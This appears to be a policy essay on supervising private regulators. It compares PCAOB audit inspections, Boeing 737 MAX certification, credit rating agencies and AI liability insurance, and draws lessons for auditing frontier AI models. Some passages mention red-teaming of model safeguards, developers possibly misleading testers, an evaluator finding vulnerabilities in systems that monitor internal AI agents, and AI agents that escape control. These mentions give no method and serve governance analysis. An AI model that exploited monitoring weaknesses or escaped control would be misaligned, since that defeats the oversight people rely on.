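The PCAOB's latest results are surprisingly good for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, PwC and KPMG), which audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market. The share of their inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It reached 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 rates as 5 per cent for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. The rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still about a third. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority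 of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors also faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they reviewed.

Either the Big Four got much better in a single year or their supervisor, the PCAOB, got more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a sceptical commentary, estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the latest fall in the firms' deficiency rate. If the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The commentary also notes that the board dated all four reports on the same day the year before, but spread them over nine weeks this time. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, so one explanation, which the commentary admits is speculation, is that the board or the SEC removed some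 of the inspectors' findings.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents the results as meaningful progress, though the Center represents the audit firms. According to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026), PCAOB staff reported in October that a broad range of firms had continued to improve. At Deloitte, inspectors picked the same number of audits at random and the same number for their risk in 2024 and 2025, so a shift toward random selection does not explain the better figures there. Inspectors could still have chosen easier cases among the risky ones, or judged them more gently.

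Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because each finding is a judgement and the law keeps most of the process secret. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team could have returned to the factory to measure again, and a reading of 200 milligrams would have been over the limit no matter who ran the pollution board.

The suspicion has a political background. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the five board members and made Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young auditor, chair (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). Disciplinary actions had already fallen from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties had halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June 2026 the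 board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

The SEC's chief accountant has also suggested that inspectors look more at firms' quality-management systems and less at individual audits. An outgoing board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that the board could then employ fewer inspectors. That is probably right, because reviewing a firm's procedures takes less knowledge of auditing than reviewing its audits. But an inspector who read only Deloitte's sampling policy would have missed the sample that was too small.

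### Rerunning an AI assessment

Some AI tests, such as China's refusal test, are almost as easy to repeat as a chimney reading. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering each of 500 forbidden questions, two honest runs of the test will usually give refusal rates within about 2.7 percentage points of each other. If a private regulator reported 99 per cent and the back-check found 90 per cent, an official who knew little about AI could see that something was wrong.

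The second team would need the same version of the model, with the same filters, settings and scoring rules. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested one of Meta's openly available models and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. Before an agency can use back-checks to catch lax regulators, someone with more expertise than the checking itself requires has to write down the method in enough detail for two competent teams to get the same result.

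Current practice is far from this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products, and that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper recommends that audit procedures be "automated, transparent, and reproducible" wherever feasible. Many of its several dozen authors, including Dean Ball, work for organisations that assess AI or advocate outside assessment, so they know the field well but also have an interest in its growth.

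Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

A big problem for back-checks of AI models is that a developer could mislead the second team in the same way as the first. In Gujarat, the second team took its own sample from the factory's outlet. A second team checking an AI model would normally test whatever copy the developer provided, and would rely on the developer's account of how that copy matched the model customers use. If the developer misled both teams, their results would agree.

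AI systems also change faster than factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. An agency could require developers to keep a frozen copy of everything the private regulator tested. A back-check on that copy would show whether the first report was accurate when it was written, which the agency needs to know to catch a lax private regulator, but not whether the current system is safe.

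Other parts of an AI assessment are difficult to repeat even with full access. If one red team fails to break a model's safeguards and a second succeeds, the safeguards are clearly weak, but the first team may have been careful and unlucky. A laboratory trial with novices takes far longer than a refusal test, and needs new novices each time because the first group has learned the procedure. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. Much of that evidence comes from interviews, and an employee who has answered the questions before will be better prepared the second time.

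For these parts of an assessment, the agency would have to read the private regulator's files, as the PCAOB reads auditors' files. It could require private regulators to keep every prompt, transcript and failed attack, along with their notes on why they stopped testing when they did. The FRONTIER Act would let officials request the materials behind a report and order a repeat assessment, but it takes someone who has done such work to see that a red team gave up too early. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Its inspectors would have a harder job than the PCAOB's in one respect, because standards for outside assessment of AI are still at an early stage, whereas the PCAOB can cite the paragraph of a written standard that an auditor broke.

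### Who chooses and pays the checker

Gujarat's reform took away the plants' choice of auditor, but a regulatory market depends on developers choosing their regulator. If an agency assigned private regulators at random and paid them from a common fund, it would remove most of the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the competition for clients that is the main reason for having a market.

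Brundage and colleagues suggest milder remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Enforcing most of these rules would take only audit expertise. The rules would make leniency less profitable, but a private regulator that expected to lose a client by failing the client's model would still have a reason to pass it.

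As a compromise, developers could choose their private regulator while the agency chooses the back-checker, funded by a levy on developers. This would keep competition in the main market and copy the part of the Gujarat system that exposed false reports. But the engineering colleges made good back-checkers partly because they could never audit those plants, so they had nothing to gain from pleasing the plants or discrediting the auditors. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and most of them would be competing for the same handful of developers as clients. A public testing institute would not need to win clients, but the government would then have to hire and keep the experts that a regulatory market was supposed to let it do without.

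## Aircraft certification and credit ratings: whether supervision failed for lack of knowledge or of will

Two of the best-known failures of delegated oversight are the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, and the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases a government agency let private organisations do most of the technical checking. Hadfield and Clark cite both as failures to invest in oversight, which would mean that a regulatory market can avoid them if government spends enough and uses its powers. Another possible explanation is that the supervisors could no longer judge the work they supervised, in which case a bigger budget would have helped only if it had been spent on hiring people who could.

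Supervision can fail for four reasons. The supervisor may lack information because nobody tells it what it needs to know, or it may lack the expertise to understand what it is told. The private checker may lack an incentive to be strict. Or the supervisor may have the knowledge and power to act but lack the will.

### How Boeing's own employees certify its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new type of airliner. Every aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work, and the agency has done so for more than half a century, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best.

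The FAA used to appoint these delegates individually. Its engineers assessed each candidate's competence and ethics, and the delegates dealt directly with those engineers. In 2005, the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which lets a manufacturer run a unit of its own employees who act on the agency's behalf. When the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the members of its unit.

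Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Those figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Each Boeing airliner programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new to the work. A supervisor can be much smaller than the organisation it supervises, but these engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept for itself.

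The FAA was supposed to keep whatever was novel or critical to safety and delegate the rest. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, takes these counts from a timeline by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2020).

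### The approval of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people on board.

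Boeing had evidence of the danger by 2012. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and House staff found no evidence that any of them did.

In 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. An internal email warned that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed.

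Boeing designed the original MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended the software to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. It did not update the safety assessment, so the software the FAA certified was two revisions ahead of the version Boeing had assessed. In 2016, a delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that repeated activation violated no requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA.

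The documents that did reach the FAA were hard to use. Boeing had produced many of them by revising paperwork for the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several files. The agency received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. It had planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated that review to Boeing as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned from the paperwork how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the controls.

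The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### What the FAA lacked

The FAA lacked information, but that does not fully explain its failure, because an expert supervisor would have asked for what nobody had offered. An engineer who knew that software could push the nose down by itself would want to know how many sensors it used and what would happen if one failed, since aircraft engineers routinely try to ensure that no single fault can cause a crash. The international team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If so, the agency had people who could have judged MCAS but did not assign them to do it.

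The FAA's expertise was thin in some places. It had very few certification specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and Boeing's most dangerous assumption was about how pilots would react. Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. The international team also suggested that these engineers may have lacked the insight to assess Boeing's compliance "due to lack of involvement". On that reading, they could not judge Boeing's work because they had not followed it, rather than because they were incompetent.

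Boeing's delegates had weak incentives to be strict. The FAA engineer Mike Dostert writes in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls* that Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines carried a $280 million penalty if the MAX required extra pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

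Dostert thinks the FAA mainly lacked will. He points out that it had the authority to review MCAS itself, and that its Seattle office had certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with fewer staff than it had when he wrote. This is a useful reply to the FAA's acting head, who told Congress that taking over the delegated work would require 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. But the comparison proves less than Dostert suggests, because the FAA also relied on Boeing's engineers for the older jets, even if it approved those engineers itself. He also reports that an FAA manager told investigators the agency had delegated MCAS because of limited resources and a tight schedule, which fits Hadfield and Clark's diagnosis well.

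In other cases, FAA managers had expert advice and rejected it. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

The FAA's decisions between the two crashes are also hard to blame on ignorance. In December 2018, the agency estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It had already told pilots how to respond to a false activation, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. Officials may have believed that the instructions made the risk acceptable for a few months, but they already knew about the system and had an estimate of the danger.

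Even after the grounding, the FAA did not always act independently of Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### How far Boeing's delegates resemble a private regulator

The FAA describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company", but DOT OIG's 2021 report found that the unit's structure did not ensure adequate independence. A licensed private regulator would be a separate firm that government could replace with a competitor, whereas the FAA would have to do the work itself if it withdrew Boeing's authority. The conflict of interest in a regulatory market would therefore probably be weaker than in the MAX case, although an independent firm would still want to keep its clients.

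The case may understate how hard it is to get information. Boeing's delegates worked inside the company, and several knew about the ten-second test. An outside firm might never have heard of it unless it had a right to see records of such tests and knew to ask for them. Even if it had, the government would have depended on the firm to pass the warning on.

### Reform, four missing bolts and the return of Boeing's powers

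In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on delegates, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). It also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The new law requires the FAA to approve the individual members of units like Boeing's, assign them advisers from its own staff, and review manufacturers' assumptions about pilots before delegating certification of certain critical design features. Congress thus responded to a failure of delegation partly by requiring more public expertise, as the European Union did after the breast-implant scandal.

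The reforms left some problems unsolved. The FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a review that the 2020 law required, contains 27 findings. The panel learned that Boeing's delegates doubted they would be safe from retaliation. DOT OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, and one of them is to update the rules on adding new technology to older designs.

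In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, then put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. An inspector doesn't need to understand flight software to notice missing bolts or a missing record. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. Yet when the FAA audited MAX production for six weeks after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product checks, the *New York Times* reported. The FAA already had the auditing and checking expertise to find these problems once it looked. This case is better evidence for Hadfield and Clark's diagnosis than the approval of MCAS.

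The FAA has since given some powers back to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, and from September that year the company and the agency took weekly turns issuing the certificates. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA restored Boeing's full authority to issue them in July 2026 because both sides were making similar findings. The FAA had limited MAX production to 38 a month after the panel failure, but by then it had gradually raised the limit to 47.

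Taking turns certifying aircraft was a rough back-check, but Boeing and the FAA certified different aircraft, and Boeing's staff knew that the agency was watching their results. The comparison also tested only whether finished aircraft were fit for delivery. The flaw in MCAS was part of the approved design, so every MAX built to it had the flaw, and two honest inspectors would have agreed that the aircraft was fit for delivery.

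The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. A new audit may establish whether they use that time well. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began examining the agency's oversight of manufacturers and suppliers in November, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens* (2026).

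### Credit ratings with the force of law

Credit rating agencies are a closer match to private regulators. They are separate firms that compete for business, and the companies and banks that issue bonds usually pay them to rate those bonds. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and triple-A is the top grade.

In 1975, the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. Other rules then used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy and to decide how much capital banks and insurers needed. Many investors could not easily hold a bond without a recognized rating, so issuers had to buy one. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were selling regulatory permission as much as information.

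The SEC hardly examined how the agencies produced their ratings. Its staff recognised an agency by letter, mainly on evidence that investors already trusted it. This way of licensing needs almost no expertise, because it relies on investors' judgement. But a new agency struggled to win investors' trust without recognition. Mergers also reduced the number of recognised agencies to three by the end of 2002: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

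The SEC asked for comments on its approach in 1994 and proposed formal criteria in 1997 and again in 2005, but adopted none. In 2006 Congress passed a law that set up a system for registering and inspecting credit rating agencies. The SEC's rules under it took effect in June 2007, when the market for risky American mortgages was already collapsing.

By then, the agencies had given triple-A ratings to thousands of securities built from those mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis.

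### What a supervisor would have needed to see

Many of the ratings depended on an assumption about whether borrowers would default together. Suppose a security is backed by ten bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and loses money only if at least five of them default. The chance of a loss is about 1 in 600 if the defaults are independent, and 1 in 10 if all ten bonds always default together. The real chance is somewhere between, and for mortgages it depends heavily on how likely house prices are to fall across the whole country at once.

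An auditor could confirm that an agency had run its model correctly and still not know which of those figures was closer to the truth. Judging that takes expertise in finance. Some people had that expertise, since a few hedge funds made fortunes by betting against the securities. The SEC could probably have hired such people, but it had no programme for examining rating models.

Other problems were easier to find. The SEC began examining the three largest agencies in August 2007 and published its findings in July 2008. It found that the agencies had struggled with the number and complexity of the new securities, that they had few written procedures for rating them, and that some analysts took part in discussions about fees. One analyst complained that her firm's model did not capture half of a deal's risk, but added that it "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Once examiners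 had access to her messages, they needed very little financial theory to see that something was wrong.

The SEC's supervision of the rating agencies failed for several reasons. The SEC had little information because it rarely looked, and before 2007 it had little legal power to do so. It did not use the expertise needed to question the agencies' models. The agencies had poor incentives, because an issuer that disliked one agency's likely rating could hire another. The SEC also spent more than a decade considering criteria without adopting any, which suggests a lack of will, though Congress shares the blame for waiting until 2006 to act. Hadfield and Clark are right that government had not invested in oversight. But the SEC had never seriously tried to judge the ratings, so we cannot tell from this episode how much expertise that would have taken.

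### Experts who may not judge the ratings

In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, and created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC. The office must examine every recognised rating agency each year. Its examiners review conflicts of interest, internal controls, governance, the handling of complaints, and whether the agency follows its own rating methods. The law requires the office to employ people who understand corporate, municipal and structured debt.

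The 2006 law places an unusual restriction on those experts. The SEC may not regulate "the substance of credit ratings" or the procedures and methodologies an agency uses to determine them. Examiners can ask whether an agency's board approved a model and whether analysts applied it as published, but they cannot order the agency to replace an assumption about house prices because it is too optimistic.

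There is a reasonable case for the restriction. If officials approved rating methods, investors might treat every rating as a government guarantee, and the agencies might all adopt the same mistaken method. An agency that rates government debt should also be able to give a poor grade without fearing that officials will punish it. But the restriction leaves supervisors with little more to check than an accreditor would have.

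In 2021, the SEC accused Morningstar Credit Ratings of letting analysts adjust important assumptions for individual commercial-property loans without adequately disclosing this or controlling how they did it. The SEC did not have to prove that any rating was wrong. Morningstar settled the following year for $1.15 million.

The office publishes its main findings annually, usually without naming the agencies at fault. In the 2020s, most have been failures that a good auditor would recognise: agencies departed from their own methods or procedures, kept incomplete records, or enforced their conflict-of-interest rules poorly. In September 2024, the SEC fined six agencies a total of more than $49 million for failing to preserve staff's electronic messages, a kind of record that the 2008 examination had shown to be important.

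The SEC can also suspend an agency's recognition for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity. In deciding this, it must consider whether the agency's ratings of those securities have been inaccurate over a sustained period, which is close to the measurement of results that Hadfield and Clark recommend. This test would have been of little use before 2007, because rising house prices had kept defaults low and made the mortgage ratings look accurate.

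### Whether delegation wore down public expertise

Leicht fears that public capacity will atrophy once private regulators do the daily work, which would make a supervisor worse the longer it delegates. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight in this way. The best evidence is that FAA engineers lost a routine way of learning about the aircraft. They used to talk regularly to the delegates they had chosen, but under the new system a delegate with a problem had to try to solve it inside Boeing first.

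FAA staff may also have shifted their attention to the problems they could still see. In 2015, DOT OIG found that the FAA's oversight of delegated organisations often found minor problems such as paperwork errors, and little related to the loss of critical systems. The OIG blamed poor guidance, tools and data analysis, so delegation was at most part of the cause.

In a survey that ended in early 2020, 54 per cent of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But the survey measured employees' opinions rather than their skill, and only a quarter of the safety staff who received it responded.

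Nobody seems to have measured the FAA's expertise before and after it expanded delegation. The international team could not establish how experienced the Boeing office's ordinary engineers were. But the FAA seems to have kept a good deal of expertise. Its specialists objected to the rudder cables and the lightning protection, and they were right often enough that House investigators worried about managers overruling them. In June 2019, three months after the grounding, FAA test pilots working in a simulator found another flaw in the MAX's flight-control computer. On this evidence, the FAA had lost more of its familiarity with Boeing's current work than of its ability to understand aircraft. An agency can regain that familiarity by taking back delegated work, if it still employs people who can do it.

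The SEC had little expertise in rating methods, and relying on recognised agencies removed much of its reason to acquire any. American insurance regulators had more expertise, because they ran their own office to assess the bonds that insurers held, but in 2004 they exempted most rated bonds from its review. After the mortgage ratings failed, they turned to outside firms rather than bring that analysis back in-house, hiring PIMCO, an investment company, in 2009 to estimate the losses on about 18,000 mortgage securities, and later BlackRock for securities backed by commercial property. The regulators got their estimates quickly, but both firms were among the world's largest bond investors, so the regulators had a new conflict of interest to supervise.

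## Ways to supervise with less expertise

A licensing agency that relies on outside expertise, as American insurance regulators did with PIMCO, has to trust the outsider's motives as well as its competence. This can still be worthwhile if the outsider loses money when it is wrong, or if officials can check an answer more easily than they could produce it.

### Insurers in place of private regulators

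Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes in AI Frontiers that developers be required to buy liability insurance, and that insurers do the checking that private regulators do in a regulatory market. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It could hire the same specialists as a private regulator, make cover conditional on particular safeguards, and reassess a developer that starts a large training run or releases a model for anyone to download. Government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe.

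Insurers offer good precedents. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, is a closer parallel. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the insurer keeps nuclear engineers on staff, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what its inspectors find.

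Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk in other fields. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that insurance seems to make firms more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent pollution. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers have done little to reduce their customers' risk. These insurers typically send a long questionnaire, which misses how a company has actually configured its defences. They then base the premium mainly on revenue and industry, so a company saves little by improving its security. Insurers that ask harder questions risk losing customers to insurers that don't, so they are tempted to ask easier ones, and private regulators face much the same temptation.

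Trout replies that even with crude premiums, developers pay more for doing more of a risky activity. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a specific safeguard, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. But insurers have to know which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers, after two decades in the business, often lack good evidence on that.

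Insurance also depends on liability law, because a developer has no need to insure against harms it doesn't have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance would probably not work without liability. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers cannot price AI risk until government sets clear liability standards.

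The liability standard affects how much expertise courts need. Under ordinary negligence law, a judge or jury has to decide what a careful developer would have done. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would instead make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. They would still have to prove that the AI model caused the harm, which could be difficult if a terrorist had also used textbooks and a search engine.

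### Catastrophes too large for a premium

Weil accepts that premiums will reflect only the losses an insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer that can pay at most $2 billion covers a developer whose models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is $2 million. It would charge for one five-hundredth of the expected damage, and would have correspondingly little reason to pay for tests that might reduce the risk.

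Even when the insurer can pay the losses, a bad estimate of a rare event can take years to show. If the true annual chance of a claim is 1 in 100 and the insurer charges as though it were 1 in 1,000, the insurer still has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, it can undercut rivals that estimated the risk correctly.

Solvency supervision is supposed to prevent this. European rules generally require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Officials can test a car insurer's figures against decades of claims, but for frontier AI somebody has to estimate how bad the worst year in 200 would be, which is a large part of the question government hoped to leave to insurers.

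The insurance group AIG is a cautionary example. Before 2008, it sold protection on mortgage securities through a unit that state insurance supervisors had no authority over. Its managers considered losses almost inconceivable, but the government later committed about $182 billion to rescue the company.

Trout would deal with the problem by requiring only the leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. Developers could not use an insurance company they owned, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Officials would then have to trust a rating agency for part of the assessment of the insurer's solvency.

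Trout doesn't expect an ordinary market to supply such cover. From conversations with insurers, he concludes that supply would probably fail if the required cover went much above $500 million. He would therefore push developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if the developers refused. Either the mutual or the pool would probably be a monopoly. An article from the Institute for Law & AI explains why that could help. A fireproof house also protects the houses around it, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, while an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood gains from the protection of the other houses too. Similarly, a mutual covering every leading developer would gain from safety research that helped them all.

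This is a serious proposal, but it gives up the competition between private regulators that Hadfield and Clark want. The mutual would also get much of its expertise from the developers, whose engineers might work there on loan.

Insurers currently offer far less than $2 billion of cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the limit on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI could reportedly get about $300 million of cover in total. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies.

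CSIS says this is mainly because insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* similarly blames a lack of independent evaluation of models. To fix this, CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations. If CSIS is right, insurance cannot replace licensed private regulators, because insurers need the regulators' reports to set sensible premiums.

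Government could make a catastrophe bond a condition of a developer's licence, and then it would at least not have to assess whether anyone could pay for a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put up the money in advance, a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose their money.

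Officials could also use the interest rate to estimate how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Investors who accept 4 per cent a year above the safe rate presumably think the annual chance of losing everything is below 4 per cent. But investors may know no more about the models than insurers do, and someone has to define the catastrophe precisely enough for a court to decide whether it has happened.

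Government could also act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory fee on each large training run, with independent experts modelling the risk. Officials would then have to choose the experts.

Insurance therefore leaves government with less to judge about ordinary harms, because regular claims show which insurers understand the risks. Weil wants targeted public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. He adds that many precautions, such as better security against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. This argument is reasonable for stolen models and agents that escape control, but weaker for bioweapons, because paying claims over a chatbot's bad advice gives an insurer little reason to test the chatbot's knowledge of virology.

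### Borrowed experts

Outside panels, like those the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult, are common in American government. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly asks committees of outside specialists to vote on new medicines. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the agency disagreed with its committees 22 per cent of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually because it was stricter. It could do so because its own scientists had studied the same evidence. An agency without such staff can ask a panel for advice, but has no good grounds for rejecting that advice or for choosing a side if the panel splits.

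Agencies can also borrow engineers from AI companies for a year or two. These engineers know current methods, but they may expect to go back and may still own shares in their old employer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that staff who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An auditor can find such conflicts of interest, but it is harder to know how much they have affected an engineer's technical advice.

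In the autumn of 2026, two developers began to put outside evaluators inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

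Close access has found problems. Before these arrangements, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A licensing agency that read only finished reports would have had little chance of finding them.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks, but such examiners do not always catch problems promptly. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its London office, although its main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had stopped sending some routine reports on the portfolio and that the supervisor was slow to notice. The bank had also switched to a new risk model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. Those examiners had legal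 authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money from the developer.

The pool of evaluators is also very small. METR is part of both companies' arrangements, and it had already assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This gives its staff a rare view across the industry, but a blind spot at METR could affect the scrutiny of all four companies.

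Adding assessors helps only if they make different mistakes. If four assessors each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and their errors are unrelated, all four will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all use the same flawed method, the chance that all four miss it stays at 30 per cent. If each has a different scope, perhaps only one of them will examine the area that contains the flaw.

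Koivula and Tlaie would make assessors less financially dependent on the companies they assess by having the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, at perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, each company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. It would still have to decide which assessors were competent, and with only a handful of organisations to rotate among, each company would soon be back with its first assessor.

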